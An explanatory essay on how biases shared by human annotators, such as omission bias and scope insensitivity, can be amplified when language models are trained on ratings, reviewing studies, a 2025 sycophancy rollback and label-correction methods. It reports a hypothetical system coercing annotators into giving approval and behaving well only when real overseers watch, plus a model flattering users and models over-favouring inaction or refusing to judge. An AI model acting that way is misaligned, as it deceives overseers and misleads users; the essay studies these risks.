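Yudkowsky concludes in item 20, quoted in the first section, that a system that perfectly maximised the rewards people assign would kill them. In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre accepts that ratings contain systematic errors but asks John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, "Why is a reward model that's a little off, in a predictable direction, catastrophic?" Tyre would expect such a model to lose only some value, and only in the places where it is wrong.

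Wentworth replies that a reward model that is slightly off everywhere would be fine. But he argues that human ratings are close to what people want in some regions and wildly off in others, and that a strong optimiser will end up in the regions where they are wrong. In one of his everyday examples about happiness, queues may take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of the memory, so people's ratings afterwards are a poor guide to how the day felt.

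The harmless half of his answer is a theorem, and a short one. Let $V$ be true value and $U$ the learned score, and suppose the two never differ by more than $C$. If the system picks answer $a$ and the truly best answer is $a^*$, then

$$V(a) \ge U(a) - C \ge U(a^*) - C \ge V(a^*) - 2C$$

So the loss is at most $2C$, however hard the system searches. For a fixed bonus $b$ on inaction, the loss on any one choice is at most $b$. Tyre is therefore right about a reward model whose error is small on every option the system can reach.

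Tyre also offers a counterexample from his own life. At 20 he tried to read as many pages a day as possible, and drifted towards light, easy books. He thinks the metric was merely imperfect, and didn't fail in some remote region. But pages per day badly overrates easy books, and he could choose those from the start, so the region where a measure fails doesn't have to be remote.

In the comments, a reader argues that we don't need even approximate correctness everywhere, citing the results for independent errors with light tails. Another commenter thinks independence is the wrong default assumption, because the error is the difference between $U$ and $V$, so maximising $U$ tends to find cases where that difference is large. The objection is fair, and the experiments on summaries support it.

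Mathematics alone doesn't establish item 20's claim that the result would be deadly. Wentworth expects training to produce a system that aims at the rating process itself, because pursuing good ratings earns more reward than pursuing good outcomes whenever the two conflict in training. Once deployed with enough power, such a system might lock the annotators into suits that force them to press the thumbs-up button. Tyre objects that annotators would punish anything like that in training, and that a system might learn "don't hurt people" long before it had a detailed model of its annotators. Wentworth answers that a capable system could distinguish simulated people from the real annotators, and treat only the simulated people well, because the real annotators were watching.

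Tyre ends up half persuaded. Wentworth himself points out that item 20 describes what happens if a system optimises hard for human ratings, and leaves open whether training on labels produces such a system. We can't determine that from the bound or the theorems, nor how wrong the ratings are in the worst region.

A small version of the problem appeared in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using people's judgments of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. Anyone watching from that angle would probably have made the same mistake, so adding annotators wouldn't have helped much.

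### Does robustness to bad labels answer the worry?

In the image experiments described in the previous section, Rolnick and colleagues found that networks can learn from mostly random labels. One could argue that if networks tolerate that much error, biased ratings might lower performance by a few points at worst.

The argument has two gaps. First, the networks' tolerance ends where most people give the wrong label, as in the cases item 20 describes. Second, the reported accuracy is an average over ordinary images not selected for difficulty, and a system that searches for the highest score doesn't sample ordinary cases. In the quirk example, the score was exactly right for 99.9% of answers, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers still lost more than half its value.

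Defenders of current methods can point out that a language model gets most of its abilities from predicting text, and that RLHF then changes it only moderately, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. On the rising part of Stiennon's curve, optimising against an imperfect reward model improved the summaries. Threats and bribes to annotators would be far from what the original model writes, so the penalty should discourage them. This is a good reason to doubt that today's training amounts to the perfect maximisation in item 20, although it depends on developers stopping the optimisation in time. The argument is less reassuring about omission bias, because the original model already produces plenty of cautious advice, and training can favour that advice with little increase in KL divergence.

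### A model that flattered its users

A shared preference caused visible trouble in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model praised and agreed with users whether or not they were right. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the selection problem when it defines sycophancy partly as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without improving the answers.

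OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. It first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

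In the terms used above, the new ratings raised $b$ for flattery, and a bigger user base would not have lowered it.

OpenAI's checks before release failed. It gave the new model to a small number of users, and they liked it. Their approval came from the same taste that had helped cause the problem, so it wasn't independent evidence of quality. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

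OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

Sharma and colleagues had already reported the preference in 2023, and the AI judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests showed it more strongly than people did.

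A taste for flattery is not a moral bias, and few people would defend it as a principle, but the mechanism would be the same for a moral bias. Users noticed the flattery within days because it was irritating. They might not notice a moral bias they share, because advice that reflects it would seem sensible to them.

### What would happen with many lives at stake?

The first harm is that optimisation can turn a slight bias into near-uniform advice. Under the KL penalty, the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{U/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the biased dataset of the previous section, 57% of labels favoured inaction, and the reward model learned to score it 0.3 higher than action. Suppose the original model recommended each equally often. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model recommends inaction 57% of the time, the same rate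 as the annotators. At $\beta = 0.1$ it does so 95% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.03$ almost always. At the two lower values, a patient who asked the model several times would get nearly the same advice each time, whereas several annotators would probably have given both opinions.

The cost of that advice depends on how many people follow it. In Ritov and Baron's first experiment, 80% of subjects would have rejected a vaccine that kills 9 children for every 10 it saves from the disease. If the disease kills 10 in 10,000, rejecting the vaccine costs one life in a town of 10,000 children and 10,000 lives in a country of 100 million. An adviser optimised for those subjects' approval would give the town and the country the same answer. The bound on the loss still holds, but it is in units of reward, and if a unit of reward corresponds to a death rate, it can stand for any number of deaths. (Whether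 refusing is worth that price is the earlier dispute about targets.)

If omission bias leads annotators to mark down harm that an autonomous system causes but not harm that it lets happen, the system can also score better by setting up processes that will do harm unless someone stops them, and then leaving them alone. Annotators would probably object if they saw the set-up, but if they saw only the last step, they would record an omission.

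Scope insensitivity does more damage as the numbers grow, because the gap between the score and the true value widens. Suppose a planner valued projects at the average amounts from Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler's flood study and added them up. It would rank six separate rescues of one person each, worth £79,050 in total, above a single rescue of 10,812 people, worth about £76,000. It could also raise its score without saving any more people by describing the large rescue as 10,812 rescues of one person each, worth about £142 million in total.

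No participant chose the six over the thousands, and probably none would. The planner's mistake comes from adding up answers people gave one at a time. If the training data contained direct comparisons between small and large groups, the reward model would learn to rank the larger group first. It might still get the size of the difference wrong, which a planner needs to weigh one large project against many small ones.

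A commenter on the dialogue gives a related example. The commenter believes, without offering data, that most people asked for the highest cost worth paying to save one child from leukaemia will answer that no cost is too high. A system that applied this answer literally would spend a whole health budget on one child. People who say this usually don't act on it, since they have other bills to pay and other children to think of.

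Developers can limit such extreme errors by capping the reward, which also prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But a cap causes problems when the stakes really are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system whose capped reward gives it no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. Similarly, if the reward for saving lives were capped, the system would rate a plan that saves ten thousand people and one that saves ten million as equally good when both were above the cap, even if every annotator had valued the numbers correctly.

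## Do trained models show the moral biases of the people who rated them?

If annotators slightly favour inaction and training strengthens that preference, a trained model should favour inaction more than people do. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people and reports this pattern. It also reports that models, unlike people, were biased towards answering "no", and gives evidence that both biases come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Human ratings of answers are one part of that training, but the paper's four studies don't show that the ratings cause the biases.

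### The same dilemmas for people and models

In the first study, 285 people from a representative American sample and four models responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. Thirteen dilemmas set the best overall result against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, where self-interest conflicts with the good of the group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

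In the thirteen moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they did this whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The belief that doing harm is worse than allowing it can explain holding back when acting breaks a rule against harm, but not when acting breaks no rule.

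In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* suggest that a preference for inaction contributed to this. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. Perhaps the models had similarly strong preferences for altruism and for inaction, which would cancel out when helping required action and add up when it didn't.

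### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Suppose your roommate needs help while you are in an important meeting, and someone asks whether you will leave to help. Answering "no" means staying in the meeting, so the answer could come from a preference for inaction or from a habit of saying "no". Cheung and colleagues separated these two explanations by rewording the dilemmas in a preregistered second study with 474 people. The table shows how, using an example adapted from 404 Media.

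| Situation | Question | Someone who always helps | Someone who never changes course | Someone who always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are in the meeting | Do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
| You are in the meeting | Do you stay in the meeting? | No | Yes | No |
| You are with your roommate before the meeting | Do you go to the meeting? | No | No | No |
| You are with your roommate before the meeting | Do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |

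Most of the models leaned towards inaction and towards answering "no", so rewording a question without changing the choice it described could reverse their advice. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, says that GPT-4o did not lean towards "no".

The third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they are at fault. 404 Media reports that answers to the "yes" and "no" versions differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and by 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

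Bhatt and Ivanova note in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* that people tend to answer "yes" to yes-no questions whatever the truth is. Imitating people should therefore have made the models favour "yes", so imitation alone can't explain why they favour "no".

### Three versions of Llama

To find out where the biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The first had only learned to predict text. Llama's developer had trained the second further as a chatbot. The third, Centaur, had further training on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases and that the other two versions did not.

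This result is evidence against the idea that models simply absorb omission bias from human writing or human choices. The first version had learned from a huge amount of human writing, and Centaur had also learned from what people did in experiments, yet neither showed the bias. The chatbot version had learned, among other things, which answers people liked, and those may differ from what people would choose themselves. Someone who would leave the meeting to help might still rate an assistant higher for advising caution.

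The comparison covers only one family of models, and Centaur's training may have included few dilemmas of this kind. A model without chatbot training may also have a bias that its hesitation hides. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, uses a formula that shows how this could happen. For a dilemma that a model finds evenly balanced, the probability that it endorses one of the options is

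$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\left(\frac{\pm m}{s}\right)$$

where $m$ is how far a wording pushes the model, the sign is the direction of the push, and $s$ is how hesitant the model is. Suppose $m$ is 0.1. With $s = 1$, the two wordings give 52.5% and 47.5%, a gap of 5 percentage points that a small test could miss. With $s = 0.2$, they give 62% and 38%, a gap of about 24 points. Chatbot training could therefore reveal a bias by making the model more decisive, without making $m$ any larger.

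### Annotators, caution or format?

Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably arise from fine-tuning for chatbot use. Maier, a co-author, told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to match what the company and its users considered good behaviour. This leaves at least three explanations open.

The first explanation is that annotators slightly favour answers that advise inaction, and optimisation turns this into a strong preference. That would explain why models show more omission bias than people. It explains the lean towards "no" less well, since people don't have one. But annotators could fail to correct this lean even if they would dislike it, because someone who sees one question and one answer can't tell that the model would give the opposite advice if the question were reworded. Maier similarly concludes that asking people how much they like a model's answers is not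 enough to detect these biases.

A second explanation is that developers train models to be cautious. A model that has learned to decline risky requests may answer "no" when the only alternative is "yes". *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reports that ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally refused to judge a dilemma on the grounds that, as AIs, they had no "moral preferences". The researchers then told them to choose one of the options. If this caution explains the bias, the annotators may have had no omission bias themselves and may only have followed a developer's instructions about what a safe answer looks like.

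A model's answers may also have little to do with the dilemmas. It may tend to answer "no" or pick the last option, regardless of what the option means.

### When labels change the answer

Format can change a model's apparent values almost completely. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto in which models decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. They gave Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 50,000 scenarios, each with two options, "Case 1" and "Case 2". The model seemed to favour larger groups over smaller ones, men over women, and people who broke traffic laws over people who obeyed them. It also seemed to favour action over inaction, the opposite of omission bias.

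Oh and Demberg then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" but not the scenarios. The model now almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed. One reason is that the scenario generator had not distributed the characters evenly between the two labels. If the larger group survives in Case 1 in 60% of scenarios, a model that always chooses Case 1 will seem to prefer larger groups by 60 to 40, and one that always chooses Case 2 will seem to prefer smaller groups by the same margin.

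Takemoto found that most of the models he tested preferred to save more people. Even if the models kept that preference when the labels changed, this would not rule out scope insensitivity, because his scenarios show both groups side by side. A better test would be to ask a model, in separate conversations, how much to spend on saving 20 people and on saving 200.

Huang tested much newer models, giving twenty moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The experiments covered 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, with about 1.35 million trials. Some questions asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others asked whether it opposed it. Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first. If a lean towards "no" switches when the order switches, the cause is the position rather than the word.

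On Huang's scale, −1 means always answering "no" and 1 means always answering "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the second option accounted for −0.21. Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant what. With those labels, the model showed no clear preference for accepting or rejecting what the question proposed.

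These results support the format explanation for that model, but not for every model. GPT-5.6 Luna, with no reasoning, scored −0.08 on the ordinary test, which alone would have made it look almost unbiased. With neutral labels, it leaned towards affirmative answers by 0.42. It tended to say that it approved when asked whether it approved, and that it opposed when asked whether it opposed, whichever label stood for the affirmative answer. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same tendency more weakly. In these newer models, the bias depends on what the answer means and is the opposite of the lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found.

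Reasoning helped in some cases. It moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero. With Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of position but not the effect of the word.

When Huang let models answer in free text, they committed to one course of action in 97.5% of responses, according to both of the AI judges that classified them. These positions correlated strongly with the models' numerical ratings of the same options (median 0.87). The models therefore seem to have fairly stable positions on the dilemmas, which the yes-no format distorts. But users do ask yes-no questions, so a bias from the format can still affect the advice they get.

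Many tests of models' morals use only one form of each question, and whether this matters depends on the comparison. *A moral Turing test* reports that two models of the GPT-3.5 generation, like people, more readily accepted sacrificing one person to save several when the harm was impersonal. A constant lean towards "no" wouldn't explain this, because it would affect personal and impersonal dilemmas alike. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compared two models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, by asking each for yes-or-no answers to two dilemmas about a runaway trolley. If one model answers "yes" more often, it may be more willing to sacrifice one person for five, or it may just have a weaker lean towards "no".

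### Inaction in both frames

Lee and colleagues measure omission bias, which Huang's main experiments don't. Their test set, OMIT, has 218 dilemmas, each written in two mirrored frames, including the one about the injured deer. Choosing to do nothing in both frames counts as omission bias.

| Model | Does nothing in both frames | Intervenes in both | Prefers the same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
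| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| *Additional models* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |
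| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 72% |

In the three model families with two sizes (the number before the B is the parameter count in billions), the larger model was less likely to do nothing in both frames. Lee and colleagues don't treat this as a general law, because the models may also have been trained differently. A model with a low rate of omission bias can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the lowest rate in the table, but it intervened in both frames in nearly a quarter of dilemmas.

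These rates are for dilemmas that Lee and colleagues chose for their difficulty. The researchers had an AI model answer 657 dilemmas from the viewpoints of five moral theories, and kept those where at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On average, the eight main models did nothing in both frames in about 30% of the selected dilemmas, but in only about 12% of a random sample of the rest. The inequality from the deer example predicts this difference if the outcomes of a difficult dilemma seem about equally good, because even a modest handicap on intervening then produces inaction in both frames.

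No people took part in the study, so it can't show whether models are more biased than people. In OMIT, "no" means doing nothing in both frames, as in the first and third rows of the roommate table, so a model that always answered "no" would appear to have a complete omission bias. Cheung and colleagues designed their second study to avoid this problem.

The results for individual models don't settle how much this matters. The early version of Cheung and colleagues' paper found no lean towards "no" in GPT-4o, and GPT-4o has the lowest omission rate in OMIT, as we would expect if the rate partly measured that lean. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern less well. It almost always said "no" in one of Huang's tests, but chose to do nothing in both frames in only 18% of OMIT's dilemmas. Its lean towards "no" must therefore depend on the wording or the dilemmas. OMIT's questions are about what the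 model will do, whereas Huang's are about what it approves of or opposes.

### Prompts that replace one bias with another

Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts that might reduce omission bias. The table gives averages for the eight main models.

| Prompt | Does nothing in both frames | Intervenes in both | Prefers the same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
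| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the mirrored frame, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |

Asking models to imagine the mirrored frame nearly doubled the bias, even though comparing the two frames should expose it. Lee and colleagues suggest that models required to give a tentative answer first tend to choose inaction and then justify it. The two prompts that reduced the average bias have the model reason before it answers.

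Thinking step by step removed the models' average lean towards inaction, but not their inconsistency. Models had done nothing twice far more often than they intervened twice, but now did each about as often, so averaging their answers would cancel most of the lean. Yet 28% of the pairs were still inconsistent, down from 36%. Individual models were also not balanced. Gemma 3 27B now intervened twice in 23% of dilemmas and did nothing twice in 4%, while Llama 3.1 8B still did nothing twice in 38%.

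A model's reasoning was a poor guide to whether it had become consistent. Lee and colleagues examined 517 cases in which a model had originally done nothing in both frames. After step-by-step reasoning, the model became consistent in 270 cases, stayed biased towards inaction in 174 and switched to intervening in both frames in 73. Models appealed to something like a moral principle in 61% of the consistent cases and 62% of the cases where they intervened in both frames.

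The instruction to state a principle first also affected models very differently. It cut the omission rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 11% to 1% but raised that of Llama 3.1 8B from 49% to 90%, so testing the prompt only on the larger model would not have revealed the increase.

### What would separate the explanations?

Researchers could test the format explanation for omission bias by combining OMIT's mirrored frames with Huang's free-text answers. If a model answering in its own words still favoured inaction in both frames, neither the word "no" nor the position of an option could be the reason. They could also add questions where "yes" means doing nothing, as in the second and fourth rows of the roommate table.

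Researchers need access to the training process to tell whether a model's bias comes from its annotators or from training it to be cautious. The Llama comparison shows a difference between a model before and after chatbot training, but that training has several stages. Researchers could test a copy of the model after each one. If annotators' preferences are responsible, the bias should grow when training on those preferences begins, and the reward model should score inaction higher in both frames. If caution is responsible, the bias should grow when the developer adds examples of refusals and careful answers. If annotators were told to prefer cautious answers, both causes would take effect at the same stage, and researchers would need to compare labels from annotators with and without those instructions.

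The everyday dilemmas already provide a little evidence against a narrow version of the caution explanation, in which models hold back only when something dangerous is at stake. The models showed both biases in these dilemmas too, although safety training is not meant to stop them from doing things like helping a roommate. A general habit of caution could still extend to harmless choices.

Cheung and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have also replaced several of the newer models in OMIT. Huang tested more recent models, but only for the effects of question format. There, Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was little affected by the word, the position or the affirmative answer. If that model still chose inaction in both of two mirrored frames, question format would be unlikely to explain that choice.

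## Can a shared bias be detected and corrected?

Detecting a moral bias that annotators share requires information from outside the labels. Statistics that use only the labels compare annotators with one another, and a shared bias makes their judgments more alike. Correcting the bias also requires deciding which judgments count as mistakes.

### Agreement can rise while accuracy stays put

A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two annotators agree, $p_o$, with how often they would agree by chance, $p_e$:

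$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose annotators choose between two answers, one that recommends acting and one that recommends waiting, shown in random order. Acting is better in half of the pairs. If the pairs are so hard that the annotators guess, they agree half the time and kappa is 0. If they all instead follow the rule "prefer waiting" 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of pairs and kappa rises to 0.64, but they are still right only half the time.

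Specialists in educational testing have models that correct for examiners who mark too harshly or too kindly. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied one to 15 annotators' ratings of news summaries. In a simplified form of the model, the log-odds of a higher rating depend on $\theta_n - \rho_j$, where $\theta_n$ is the quality of summary $n$ and $\rho_j$ is the severity of annotator $j$. Three annotators were consistently lenient and three mostly severe, and adjusting for these differences changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries.

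The model estimates each annotator's severity only relative to the others. Adding 5 to every $\theta$ and every $\rho$ leaves every difference unchanged, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the whole group is 5 units too harsh. If all 15 annotators had been too forgiving of invented facts, the corrected scores would have been too forgiving as well.

### How Dawid–Skene rewards conformity

Majority voting, as *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) points out, assumes that all annotators are equally reliable. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 drops this assumption and estimates each annotator's reliability without an answer key. It belongs to the family of models that Steyvers and Miller compare to grading a test whose key is missing. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label video clips, gives the steps, which amount to the following:

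1. Guess the right label for each item from all the annotators' labels.
2. Compare each annotator with those guesses to estimate their error rate.
3. Guess again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Suppose five annotators answer 100 questions about whether to act, and the correct answer is always the option with fewer deaths. All five are right on 60 questions. On the other 40, acting would save slightly more lives, but three annotators have an omission bias and choose inaction, while the other two choose correctly. If the first guess follows the majority, it is wrong on those 40 questions, and step 2 compares every annotator with those wrong answers.

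| Annotators | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three with the bias | 60% | 100% |
| Two without it | 100% | 60% |

Step 3 then gives the biased annotators even more weight, so the guesses don't change and the method stops.

If the method had started from the right answers, it would have given the two unbiased annotators perfect scores and kept their answers. But it would still have rated this explanation as less probable than the majority's, because it requires 120 mistakes (40 from each of three people) and the majority's requires only 80. The method assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed, so when three people make the same 40 mistakes, it counts each person's answers as separate evidence of the truth.

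*Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) describes a small version of this problem, in which a very reliable annotator who shares items with five others, three of them very unreliable, will look unreliable too. Dropping the annotators who seem inconsistent, as Ghafouri and colleagues tried, can't remove a bias that the consistent ones share.

The method does well on the errors it was designed for. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with three labels per item and error rates that depended on the true category. The method recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. In principle, it can also correct a shared bias, provided people make their errors on different items. For example, if three annotators each independently miss 40% of harmful answers and never call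 a harmless answer harmful, a majority vote catches about 65% of the harmful answers. With enough items, the method can infer that "harmful" labels are reliable and "harmless" labels aren't. It then counts an answer as harmful if any annotator marked it harmful, which catches about 94%.

Omission bias is probably concentrated in particular cases rather than scattered across all of them. In Ritov and Baron's experiments, refusals were most common for vaccines that killed almost as many children as they saved.

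One way to correct a shared bias is to supply some of the correct answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine two AI classifiers, and started it from 400 items that people had labelled carefully. In the five-annotator example, known answers to some of the 40 disputed questions would be enough to show which group to believe.

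### Any behaviour fits many values

A more ambitious approach is to model how people get from values to choices, biases included, and then work backwards from the choices to the values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle the answer. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person values, and a planner $p$, which turns values into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. A pair explains the behaviour $\pi$ if

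$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behaviour and any values, some planner makes the equation true, namely the one that produces $\pi$ regardless of $R$. The 700 refusals in the vaccine example therefore have many explanations, including these four.

| What the annotators value | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths, and not causing any | Rationally |
| Fewer deaths only | With a handicap on acting |
| More deaths | With the same handicap, but always picking what serves their values worst |
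| Nothing | By a reflex to refuse |

The first row is roughly the deontologist's account, and the second is the psychologists'. Asking more questions doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Without some assumption about the planner, a system also can't rule out values by which its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

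When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that explains the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum, including the fourth row of the table and a pair in which people value exactly what they do and act on those values. A sensible account needs a longer program because it has to separate values from mistakes. The third row is about as simple as the second, since it adds only two minus signs.

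This part of the argument is less strict than the first because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this isn't the case in reasonable languages, but there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions", which no amount of observation can supply. One such assumption is "People don't want more deaths", which removes the third row. Another is "A preference that flips with the wording is a mistake". People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and from this Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share many such assumptions. People agree much less about how to choose between the first two rows, which is the choice that matters for omission bias.

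The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised the same problem in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited data about what a person would do.

### Learning the bias from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how much a few modest assumptions would help in learning people's biases. Its example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who assumes the student is rational apart from random slips can't tell that the student underestimated the work. An observer who assumes the wrong bias, such as too much weight on short-term pleasure, might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night.

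The experiments used simulated agents that moved around a grid, collecting rewards and avoiding penalties. Some agents saw only nearby rewards, some were diverted by a smaller reward on the way to a larger one, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network had to learn how an agent planned and then infer the agent's rewards. Shah and colleagues got round the impossibility result by assuming that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks. They then added one of two assumptions, either that the agent is close to rational or that the observer knows its rewards on some of the tasks.

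Learning the agent's bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned less exactly than a standard algorithm, which hurt performance far more than learning the bias helped, even when the network had seen tasks with known rewards. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about bias. They also warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so a bias measured on tasks with known rewards may not apply to other tasks.

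A bias can make choices more informative if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two prizes is larger, so the observer can't tell from the choice which one is. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger prize. Similarly, an unbiased driver who tells the friend to kill the injured deer shows only that a quick death seems better than suffering. A driver who has a known handicap $w$ on intervening and still tells the friend to kill the deer shows that a quick death seems better by more than $w$.

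### Asking different questions

The easiest way to get outside information is to ask a better question. Mirrored frames, in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes, can cancel a lean towards inaction as well as detect it. In the invented deer example, 70% of annotators did nothing when the friend was waiting for the driver's word to kill the deer, and 60% of a similar group did nothing when the friend was about to kill it. If a developer shows each version to half of the annotators and pools the labels by outcome, the deer stays alive in 70% of the first half's answers and 40% of the second half's, or 55% overall. The lean counts for the deer's survival in one half and against it in the other, which leaves a slight preference for letting the deer live.

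This correction treats the lean as an error. It cancels everyone's lean, including that of an annotator who believes that people shouldn't decide when an animal dies. Many questions also can't plausibly be reversed. A vaccination question can be, because a clinic can vaccinate children unless their parents object, but reversing a question about surgery would require a tumour that disappears unless the surgeon intervenes.

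Showing people cases side by side reduces scope insensitivity but doesn't eliminate it. People in the flood study saw all the numbers and still valued 10,812 lives only about six times as much as one life. Side-by-side comparison does little to reduce omission bias.

A developer can also ask for estimates instead of choices. The football fans in Simmons and colleagues' experiment lost their bias when they estimated the winning margin instead of picking a side. For the vaccine, annotators could estimate how many children would die under each policy, and a written rule could then choose between the policies. Annotators have no obvious way to express reluctance to act in a death count, but they also can't express a considered objection, so whoever writes the rule makes the moral judgment.

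Estimates also have shared biases, and one of them, the tendency to underestimate large quantities, is regular enough to correct. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found in *Crowd control* that on 98 questions from an earlier study, the logarithm of the crowd's typical answer was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the truth. For a true value of one million, the typical answer would be about 250,000. Dividing the logarithm of that answer by 0.9 gives the logarithm of one million, so the answer can be corrected without knowing the true value for that question.

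Jayles and colleagues tested a correction for shared bias on 216 students in groups of twelve. Each student made an estimate, saw some of the others' estimates and then answered again. The groups' accuracy improved most when the experimenters showed estimates close to the value corrected for the bias, rather than random ones or those nearest the group's median.

The 0.9 came from questions with known answers, and it helps with new questions only if their bias is about the same size. For the experiment's 36 questions, the figure was 0.88 for the old questions and 0.91 for the new ones. If the true figure were 0.88, the corrected estimate of a quantity of one million would be about 740,000, still much closer than the raw estimate. To calculate a similar figure for omission bias, a researcher would need moral questions whose answers everyone accepts, including some where acting and not acting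 do different amounts of harm.

### Correcting many labels with a few trusted ones

Developers often have many cheap labels and a few that they trust. Suppose 5,000 cheap labels average 60 on a 100-point scale. For 50 other items the developer has both kinds of label, and the trusted ones average 10 points higher. Adding this gap to 60 gives a corrected average of 70.

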